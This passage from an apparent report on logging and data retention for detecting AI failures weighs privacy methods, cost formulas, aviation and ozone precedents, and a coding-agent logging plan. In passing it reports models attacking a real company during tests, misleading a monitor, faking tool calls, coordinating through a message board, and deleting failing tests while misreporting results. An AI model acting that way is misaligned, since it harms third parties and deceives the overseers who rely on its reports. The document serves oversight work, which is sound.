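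This supports using existing records to find faults, but it is a weak basis for storing them indefinitely. The developer probably has its best case if it keeps the purpose narrow by naming the product, restricting access to a safety team, forbidding other uses and setting a deletion date. The delays in known cases give it some evidence for choosing a limit of 90 or 180 days. Even then, information about health, religion or sexuality needs a further justification under Article 9, which doesn't list a company's legitimate interest as one.

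A stated purpose also binds the developer more than it binds a court. OpenAI hadn't collected ChatGPT conversations to help newspapers prove copyright infringement.

### Providers' retention rules and the traffic nobody can study

The next table shows how much retention rules vary between products. OpenAI's rules come from its account of the preservation order. Anthropic announced its consumer rules in August 2025, and Google's figures come from its 2025 privacy information for the Gemini app.

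| Service | How long the provider keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer decides; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Never logged |
| Claude consumer accounts | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
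| Gemini app | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Businesses can often arrange for their records to be kept only briefly or not at all, so the most detailed records tend to come from consumers. But businesses also use models for long, unsupervised tasks with access to internal systems, where a failure may do more damage.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider can still run a grader while a request is in memory and keep only a count of flagged requests, if the contract permits it. This would work for a known failure, but for a novel one the provider has to rely on the customer noticing the problem and having kept its own logs.

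Such gaps affect research. Williams and colleagues excluded several kinds of traffic from their main study of ChatGPT, and each kind could contain failures that are rare or absent elsewhere.

| Excluded traffic | What the study could miss |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models | Problems in subjects that privacy-conscious people discuss |
| Temporary chats | Bad replies to questions that people don't want saved |
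| Enterprise customers | Mistakes involving company documents and internal tools |
| API | Failures caused by other companies' instructions and software |
| Codex | Deleted tests and false reports about code |
| Conversations with attached files | Invented or misread contents of a document |

Some of these exclusions were for reasons other than privacy. The researchers left out conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process them, and OpenAI does keep API logs for 30 days. A developer can fix a technical gap like this, but better software won't recover what a zero-retention customer typed.

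A larger sample doesn't reveal failures in excluded traffic either. The researchers' conclusion that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns applies only to the traffic they sampled. If a failure happened in 1% of API requests and nowhere else, a sample of ChatGPT turns would contain no cases, whether it included 700,000 turns or 700 million.

### Removing identifiers

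The simplest way to make stored conversations less revealing is to remove details that identify people. Software replaces account numbers with random codes, then replaces any names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords it finds in the text with placeholders. Williams and colleagues used conversations processed this way and published only aggregate results.

De-identification leaves a lot of private information in place. OpenAI pointed out in its appeal that its process isn't designed to remove private details that don't identify anyone. A conversation about someone's finances or immigration status can remain sensitive after the name is removed.

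Such details can also identify a person when combined. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from roughly 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from searches about her town, her relatives and her ailments. Language models make this kind of inference easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had models guess personal attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

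Removing identifiers will usually leave a rare failure visible, because most of the transcript remains, but it can hide a failure that depends on the removed details. In four of Anthropic's test runs, for example, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. If software had replaced every company name and network address with a placeholder, the attacks could have looked like part of the exercise. Anthropic's wider search also used public network addresses to find runs with internet access. Placeholders that preserve the type of detail, such as "public address" and "private address", would keep some of this evidence.

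### Reporting only large clusters

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations, adds protection by showing analysts patterns instead of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe four safeguards:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. The model that describes each remaining cluster also has instructions to omit private information.
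4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.

The minimum cluster size does the most to hide rare failures. Suppose a cluster needs at least 50 accounts. A severe failure that happened only once would never appear. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would produce about three cases in 100,000 conversations, and Clio would discard them. The developer would need about 1.75 million conversations to expect 50 cases, which would meet the minimum only if each came from a different account and Clio put them all in the same cluster.

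A minimum cluster size also doesn't strictly guarantee privacy. Someone who can see Clio's results and suspects that a person discussed an unusual subject could create 49 accounts, have similar conversations from each and check whether a cluster appears. Summaries can leak information too if a model doesn't follow its instructions.

Anthropic relaxes some of these protections for its own safety work, letting authorised staff trace a suspicious cluster back to accounts. A developer could similarly let a small team see clusters below the minimum size when a model rates them as severe. This would reveal some rare failures that the minimum would otherwise hide, but only those the model rated as severe, and it would expose the users involved.

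### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. An analysis M, which includes some random noise, satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and for any two collections of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, adding or removing a person can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ (delta). An outsider who sees the result therefore can't tell with much confidence whether that person's conversations were in the data.

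For a metric defined in advance, this protection reduces accuracy very little. If each person can add at most one case, a developer can achieve ε = 1 by adding random noise to the count, typically about 1.4 in size. GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools corresponds to about 1,450 cases in 700,000 turns, so the noise would typically change that count by about 0.1%.

Novel failures are harder because even the name of a new category can reveal something. If a report lists "agent emailed a patient's test results to the wrong clinic", and only one person had such a conversation, the heading itself exposes that person. A standard solution is to add noise to the number of people in each category and publish the category only if the result exceeds a threshold:

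threshold = 1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is about 14.1. The table shows how likely a category is to appear.

| People affected | Chance that the category appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The method has to hide any one person's presence, so a category with one person almost never appears, while one with 20 people nearly always does. OpenAI also needed to expect 20 cases of a failure in its audit, so a failure just common enough to meet that requirement could in principle still appear. But this assumes that each person contributes to only one category. If each could contribute to ten, the same guarantee would need a threshold more than ten times as high.

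Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to the kind of analysis that Clio does. It groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise, then counts keywords within each cluster and adds noise to those counts. A language model summarizes each cluster from the surviving keywords, without access to the conversations.

Language models acting as judges often preferred Urania's summaries to those of a similar system without differential privacy. An attempt to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data did little better than guessing against Urania, and only slightly better against the other system. These results are encouraging for summarising common uses of a chatbot, but they aren't evidence that Urania can find unusual misbehaviour.

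Keywords describe some failures particularly poorly. A cluster of calculator hacking might produce "browser", "rent" and "percentage", which would also fit honest calculations. It might work better to have a model first describe any mismatch between its actions and its answer, and then count the descriptions, but the threshold would still hide one-off cases.

### Analysis inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and prevents the machine's own administrators from reading it. A developer could use one to search conversations that its staff can't open:

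1. The user's device or the developer's server encrypts each conversation before storing it.
2. The sealed hardware produces a signed proof of which program it is running.
3. A separate key service checks the proof and releases the decryption key only to an approved program.
4. The program reads the conversations, and only the approved output leaves the hardware.

Google described a system of this kind in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025). A language model inside the sealed hardware classifies records, and the system adds noise to the totals before anyone sees them.

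A program running in sealed hardware can read the full text, so the hardware doesn't by itself make the results less accurate. The developer can also search old encrypted conversations by having a new grader approved and running it on them. The main loss is that analysts can't browse the records, read related records when a case looks suspicious, or notice something odd by accident.

The hardware behind trusted execution environments isn't perfectly secure. The 2025 paper TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from these environments with equipment costing less than $1,000. Other attacks infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. An approved program can also reveal too much through its output, so someone independent has to examine it.

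In November 2025, OpenAI announced that it was working on encryption that would make ChatGPT messages unreadable even to OpenAI, with automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life or plans to harm others, might reach a small team of human reviewers. Those examples mostly concern dangerous users, so a model that quietly misled people about its sources might never meet the standard for review.

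To save a rare failure, a sealed system would have to release individual transcripts that a grader flagged, and most of those would probably be harmless. The grader in the earlier example found 9 real cases and raised 100 false alarms in 100,000 turns, so reviewers would open about 11 harmless conversations for every real failure. At a billion turns a day, they would open a million harmless conversations daily. The developer could have a stronger model recheck the flags inside the sealed hardware before releasing anything. This would protect far more users but lose any failure that the stronger model misclassified as normal behaviour.

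## Deciding which signals to record

Any field a developer records might help explain a future failure, but storing, searching and protecting it takes resources. If someone can describe the failure, the developer can estimate whether a field is worth recording.

### The value of a field

The yearly value of recording a field is

value = p × (d₁ − d₀) × H − C

Here p is the yearly chance of a failure that the field would help to expose. The chance of diagnosing that failure in time is d₀ without the field and d₁ with it. H is the harm that a timely diagnosis would avoid, and C is the yearly cost of storage, review and lost privacy. Setting the value to zero gives the break-even chance:

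break-even p = C ÷ ((d₁ − d₀) × H)

Suppose it would cost the developer of a coding agent $200,000 a year to keep the full results of tool calls. The developer worries about a failure that would do $10 million of damage unless diagnosed in time, and it thinks the tool results would raise the chance of a timely diagnosis from 20% to 70%. Keeping them would then save an expected $5 million per failure (0.5 × $10 million), so the developer should keep them if it expects such a failure more often than once in 25 years, or a 4% chance each year ($200,000 ÷ $5 million).

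The gain in diagnosis is the easiest of these numbers to measure. The developer could give one team the records of 20 past failures without the tool results, and give a similar team the same records with the tool results included. If the first team solves 4 in time and the second solves 14, the estimates of 20% and 70% are reasonable. Rao and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed.

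H should include harm to users and strangers, even if the developer would never pay for it. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that AI companies have little incentive to worry about such harm. The privacy cost of logging a field should also include harm to these people. If a field would add $5 million to the damage from a breach, and a breach has a 1% chance of happening each year, the field's privacy cost is $50,000 a year.

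Developers can lower the break-even chance by storing a field without routinely reading it. Suppose $150,000 of the $200,000 is for routine review. If staff read the tool results only after a clue, the chance of a timely diagnosis might rise to 50% instead of 70%. But the developer would pay for the review only when something had gone wrong, so the break-even chance would fall from 4% to about 1.8%. False clues would raise that figure somewhat.

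Judging fields one at a time can be misleading. OpenAI traced the cause of ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins by combining the text of answers with the personality setting, and neither would have been enough alone. A field that mostly duplicates another adds little, even if it looks useful by itself.

### When nobody can name the failure

For a novel failure type, p is a guess, and a good safety record doesn't narrow it much. Five years without a failure only rules out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above 45%. Showing that the chance is below 4% would take 73 years without a failure, and the developer's product will have changed completely by then. The other numbers are guesses too, because nobody can test whether a field helps to diagnose a failure they can't describe.

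In the tool-results example, whether the field is worth keeping depends on the guess. At a yearly chance of 0.4%, the developer loses $180,000 a year by keeping it, and at 40% the developer gains $1.8 million a year.

The formula is still useful for very cheap and very expensive fields. If recording the model version costs $500 a year and helps as much as the tool results, it pays for itself when the chance of a failure is above 0.01%, so a rough guess at that chance is good enough. Storing all activations for 200 million turns would cost about $63 million a year. With the same benefits, that would lose money even if the failure were certain to happen every year.

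Conversation text falls between these extremes because it takes effort to review and can expose private information. For fields like this, developers need rules for deciding what to record that don't require them to name the failure in advance.

### Rules for failures without a name

**Developers should keep raw records rather than scores computed from them.** They can compute a new score from an old transcript, but they can't reconstruct a transcript from its score. If a record looks wrong, the software should flag it and keep it.

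**Logs should capture data that can't be regenerated.** Developers can usually regenerate activations from the exact input and the saved weights, but not tool results, web pages or users' reactions. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins during tests, it analysed activations and found weak evidence that some of Claude Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. One of the models investigated was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which shows why developers should also save the weights of versions they run but never release.

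**Logs should include identifiers that link events across runs.** These should show which agent started another, and which credentials and shared storage each agent used. Rao and colleagues report that identifiers for agents are not yet standard. They also cite a warning that even an identifier that reveals nothing by itself can help outsiders work out who a user is if they combine it with times and details of activity.

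**Some of the evidence recorded should not depend on the model's own account.** Claude's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and some of OpenAI's agents faked tool calls. Network logs and records of file changes can expose such errors if the agent has no permission to alter them.

**Developers should record versions and settings**, including the model, the system prompt, the tools, the grader and any experiment the user was part of. They can store each system prompt once and log only its hash, a short code that stays the same as long as the text does.

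The table applies these rules to four failures.

| Failure | Record that exposed or explained it | What investigators would have seen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | The tool call next to the answer | A successful browser call |
| OpenAI's message board | Links between messages and agents | Ordinary files in a package store |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious upload | Tool results from real systems | A model writing that it was in a simulation |
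| Goblins | The personality setting | A rise with no obvious source |

The rules fit these failures partly because the failures suggested them. Two older cases, from aviation and atmospheric science, are a more independent test.

### Flight recorders and the Boeing 737

In March 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled to the right and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. In September 1994 another rolled to the left and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Neither plane's flight recorder showed what the pilots had done with the controls or how the rudder had moved.

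The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, compared these crashes with two others in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995).

| Accident | Quantities recorded | What the NTSB had learned by March 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737, Colorado Springs, 1991 | 5 | No probable cause |
| Boeing 737, near Pittsburgh, 1994 | 11 | No probable cause |
| ATR-72, Indiana, 1994 | 98 | The key events, within hours of receiving the recorder |
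| Saab 340B, Louisiana, 1994 | 128 | The crew had moved the power levers into a position forbidden in flight |

These accidents had different causes, and some would have been easier to explain with any recorder. But the NTSB also investigated 12 later incidents in which a 737 rolled or its rudder moved unexpectedly, and it had little evidence except the crews' memories. It did not conclude until 1999 that a jammed valve had probably turned the Pittsburgh aircraft's rudder the wrong way.

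The recorders lacked the right data because regulators had chosen the fields to suit earlier accidents. Many of those accidents involved sudden changes in wind, aircraft running off the end of the runway, or pilots flying into the ground. Speed and altitude help explain such accidents, but investigating a loss of control requires data about the controls.

The rules also allowed airlines to record either the pilot's input or the movement of the control surface, if one could be calculated from the other. The NTSB found that in some failures the surfaces could move independently of the cockpit controls, so the calculation would be wrong in the cases investigators most needed to understand.

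The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, responded with *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997). Older aircraft that recorded 11 quantities had to record 17 or 18 within four years. Newly built aircraft had to record 57 after three years and 88 after five.

The FAA had to justify this expense without knowing which accidents the data would prevent. It estimated that refitting existing aircraft would cost $316.3 million and that the rule might prevent up to 1.43 accidents and save up to 143 lives over 20 years. That is at least $2.2 million per life. An association of aircraft manufacturers objected that the costs exceeded the benefits in every scenario. The FAA admitted it couldn't quantify the benefits precisely, but argued that cost alone was no reason to ignore the potential safety gain.

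Researchers at West Virginia University proposed a much cheaper alternative. For about $800 to $1,000 per aircraft, a neural network would estimate most of the missing quantities from the 11 that older recorders already stored. The FAA took no position on how well this worked, but rejected it because the NTSB wanted direct measurements. That was sensible given what the NTSB had found about control surfaces, because a network that has learned how aircraft normally behave may well be wrong when one behaves in a new way.

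The NTSB wanted faster recorder upgrades, especially for the 737. The FAA replied that a two-year deadline could add $170.6 million to the cost and draw effort away from Boeing's rudder redesign. It argued that better recorders could at best show where a problem was, while the redesign might prevent accidents. The same argument applies to AI developers, who could spend money on sandboxes and permissions instead of logs.

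Even the expanded list was too short. According to Lopez, an aviation journalist, the NTSB's investigation of the Pittsburgh crash showed a need to record at least four more quantities related to the rudder. The FAA (1999) proposed recording more rudder data on every 737, calling this the only available way to gather information about continuing problems. It then ordered major changes to the rudder system, after which it narrowed the proposal in *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes*. The final rule of the same name (FAA, 2008) came nine years after the first proposal and covered only aircraft built after August 18, 2000.

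### The ozone hole and the readings NASA kept

In May 1985 three British scientists, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, reported a large loss of ozone each spring over their station at Halley Bay in Antarctica. According to a popular story, NASA's satellite had measured the loss for years, but its software had discarded the low readings as errors. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, repeats this story.

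NASA's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard unit for ozone) as possible errors but didn't delete them. Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, explained this in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990). He traced the myth that the readings were deleted to a mistaken answer that a colleague had given in a television interview.

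NASA also noticed the low readings before the British scientists published theirs. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that data processing was running about nine months late, so NASA didn't process the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. The number of flags then jumped. RealClimate (2017), a blog written by climate scientists, also reports that the team saw the jump and investigated it.

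The team ruled out a fault in the satellite and checked its readings against a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths, but NASA didn't know this and became cautious about its own data. New readings from the station in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. NASA submitted a summary for a conference that December and showed the first map of the hole in August 1985, three months after the British paper.

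The stored data then showed much more than a single station could. The losses covered an area the size of a continent, and maps for the same calendar date four years apart showed a large drop over Antarctica but no visible change at lower latitudes.

NASA could also correct its early results. The software used typical ozone profiles to calculate ozone from the light that reached the satellite, and none of these profiles went below 200 units. The team extrapolated from them to make its first maps, then recalculated the maps when it had better profiles. It could not have recalculated them if NASA had stored only the calculated values.

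The case supports keeping raw data and flagging odd readings instead of deleting them. It also shows a weakness in the rule about independent evidence, since the independent measurement was the wrong one. An AI developer whose network logs conflict with a transcript should therefore keep both until it knows which is right.

More data would not have prevented the delay. In October 1983, Shanklin wrote to ask a NASA centre whether satellites could confirm the low readings at Halley Bay. The centre forwarded his letter internally, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it reached the team with the satellite data. Even if it had, the team would have had nothing to show him until it processed the data the following year.

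### Three views of what should come first

Some developers may prefer to put metrics first, because records help only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and more transcripts would not have changed their response. A metric has a definition and a threshold, and a named person can be required to respond to it. Known failures also harm users every day, and money spent on archives can't be spent on measuring or fixing those failures. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops thought that developers made too little use of the telemetry they already had.

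The same participants named two problems with relying on metrics. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people try to improve it. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The 737's recorders had a similar weakness because they collected the data that had explained earlier accidents.

The case for broad records is that a developer can delete a transcript later but can't recreate one it didn't keep. Keeping transcripts let Anthropic find that Claude had attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target, without having to predict that failure. As agents gain access to more systems, the harm from unforeseen failures grows, while the text of their sessions remains cheap to store. But an archive doesn't help if nobody searches it, and it can be worse than having no records if it leaks.

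People who put minimisation first can reply that leaks are irreversible too, and that a court can demand any logs that exist. Users bear much of this risk, often without a real choice, for a benefit that the developer can't specify. Since high enough guesses for p and H can justify storing anything, a firm limit also protects users from a developer who overestimates the value of its logs.

Minimisers can add that some safeguards work without records. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. However, it had to read transcripts to discover that they weren't. People harmed by a failure may also have no evidence of what happened if the records have been deleted.

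Much of the disagreement is about how much serious harm unforeseen failures cause, and whether developers can keep large archives secure. Known cases can't settle the first question, because they don't show how many failures remain hidden. The balance also differs between products. The case for broad records is very strong for internal tests without customer data, but the case for minimisation is much stronger for conversations about health or relationships. Coding agents are in between, because their transcripts may contain trade secrets and passwords, but the agents can also do a lot of damage.

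### What guidance and default settings leave out

Official guidance doesn't settle which fields to record. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants, reviewed 87 papers, and found no trusted standard for monitoring methods or tools. Their report describes the gaps but doesn't recommend a set of fields.

Several of the gaps concern links between records. When a product runs on many machines, its logs are hard to combine, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Participants also wanted to know who was using a system, since a child and a doctor face different risks, but finding out could mean collecting more personal data. Some didn't know what a developer should do after detecting an anomaly. This gap may matter most, because staff in the known cases often saw a warning and underestimated it.

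That leaves much of the choice to default settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common fields for a span, here the record of one call to a model.

| Level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required in some cases | Error type, conversation identifier, requested model, random seed |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, number of tokens, reason the model stopped |
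| Only if the organisation opts in | Messages to and from the model, system instructions, definitions of tools |

The defaults cover versions and settings well. They record both the model that the software requested and the one that answered, which can expose an unannounced change. But they leave out the raw text, so the two calls in the calculator-hacking example would again look almost the same. They also leave out the system instructions, so an analyst couldn't tell whether two sessions had different ones.

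These choices are reasonable because, as OpenTelemetry warns, messages are likely to contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* offers an optional way to store the chat history separately from the other records, so a developer can delete the text sooner and restrict access to it more tightly.

The conventions also list fields, including the operation, provider and model, that software should supply at the start of a call to help decide which calls to sample. These fields can't show that a tool will fail ten minutes later, so a developer that wants to keep sessions with such failures has to select them after they end.

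The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release by August 21. Developers should therefore record which version they used, or an analyst may later mistake a renamed field for a missing one.

### A plan for a coding agent

The following plan is for an imaginary coding agent that runs a million sessions a day, averaging 100,000 tokens each, in sandboxes that the developer controls. The percentages and periods are judgements based on the known cases, and a developer would need to check them against its contracts and the law.

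| Signal | Share recorded | Kept for | Who has access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and metrics for known failures | All sessions | 5 years | Product staff | They show trends and contain no text |
| Model version, settings, software version, hash of the system prompt | All sessions | 2 years | Engineers | They show when a change happened and which sessions it affected |
| Identifiers for sessions, parent agents, credentials and shared storage | All sessions | 1 year | Monitoring team | They connect actions across runs |
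| Full transcripts, including chain of thought and tool results | All sessions whose contracts allow it | 90 days | Search software; safety staff who log a reason | They can reveal failures nobody has described |
| Random sample of transcripts, with identifying details removed | 1% of those sessions | 1 year | Safety staff | It provides a baseline and dates common failures |
| Transcripts of risky sessions, such as those with blocked commands | All that a rule marks, about 1% | 1 year | Safety staff who log a reason | They preserve rare, severe cases |
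| Complaints, with any transcript the user attaches | All | 1 year | Support and safety staff | Users notice failures that tests miss |
| Network and file-change logs from the sandbox | All sessions whose contracts allow it | 180 days | Security staff; agents can't alter them | They check the model's own account |
| Transcripts of internal tests | All | 3 years | Safety staff and outside evaluators | They contain no customer data, and discovery can take many months |
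| Activations | None; keep the weights of every version used | 3 years for the weights | Research staff | Staff can recompute them from stored transcripts |
| Sessions with zero-retention contracts | Counts only, if the contract allows | 5 years | Product staff | The developer can't keep the text |

Suppose a new version of the agent starts deleting failing tests, and a programmer complains 70 days after its release. Staff can search the transcripts from those 70 days and compare them with transcripts from the 20 days before the release. They can tell from the version field whether the new model is responsible, and from the file-change logs whether the agent's reports match what it did.

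If the complaint came after seven months, most of the early transcripts would be gone. But if the agent did this in 6 of every 100,000 sessions, the random sample would include about 18 cases a month, enough to show roughly when the behaviour began. The records of a single failure in an ordinary-looking session would probably be lost.

The plan should also make one person responsible for answering each alert. That person should have the authority to stop a run and suspend the deletion of related records.

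The developer can test the plan by staging a failure. One team could make the agent misreport its test results in a few hundred artificial sessions, then wait 60 days and give another team a vague complaint. If the second team can't work out when the problem began and which version caused it, either the logs are missing a field or the team doesn't know how to use the existing ones.

At the prices assumed earlier, storing the customer transcripts would cost about $9,300 a year. Each day, a small model could read the 20,000 new transcripts in the random and risky samples for $200. If it flagged 1,000, a strong model could recheck those for another $200. If 20 of those then needed human review, at ten minutes each and $60 an hour, that would add $200. Storage and review together would cost about $228,000 a year.

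The privacy risk could cost almost as much. If a breach of the transcripts would do $20 million of harm, and keeping them raises the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, the expected cost is $200,000 a year. If the whole plan raises the chance of diagnosing a $10 million failure in time from 20% to 70%, it pays for itself when such a failure has more than about an 8.6% chance of happening each year.

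The developer can use the same formula to choose a retention period. Suppose keeping full transcripts for 30 days instead of 90 would cut the privacy cost by two thirds but lower the chance of a timely diagnosis from 70% to 50%. The extra 60 days would cost about $139,000 a year, of which only $6,000 is for storage. That would be worth paying if the yearly chance of the failure is above 7%.
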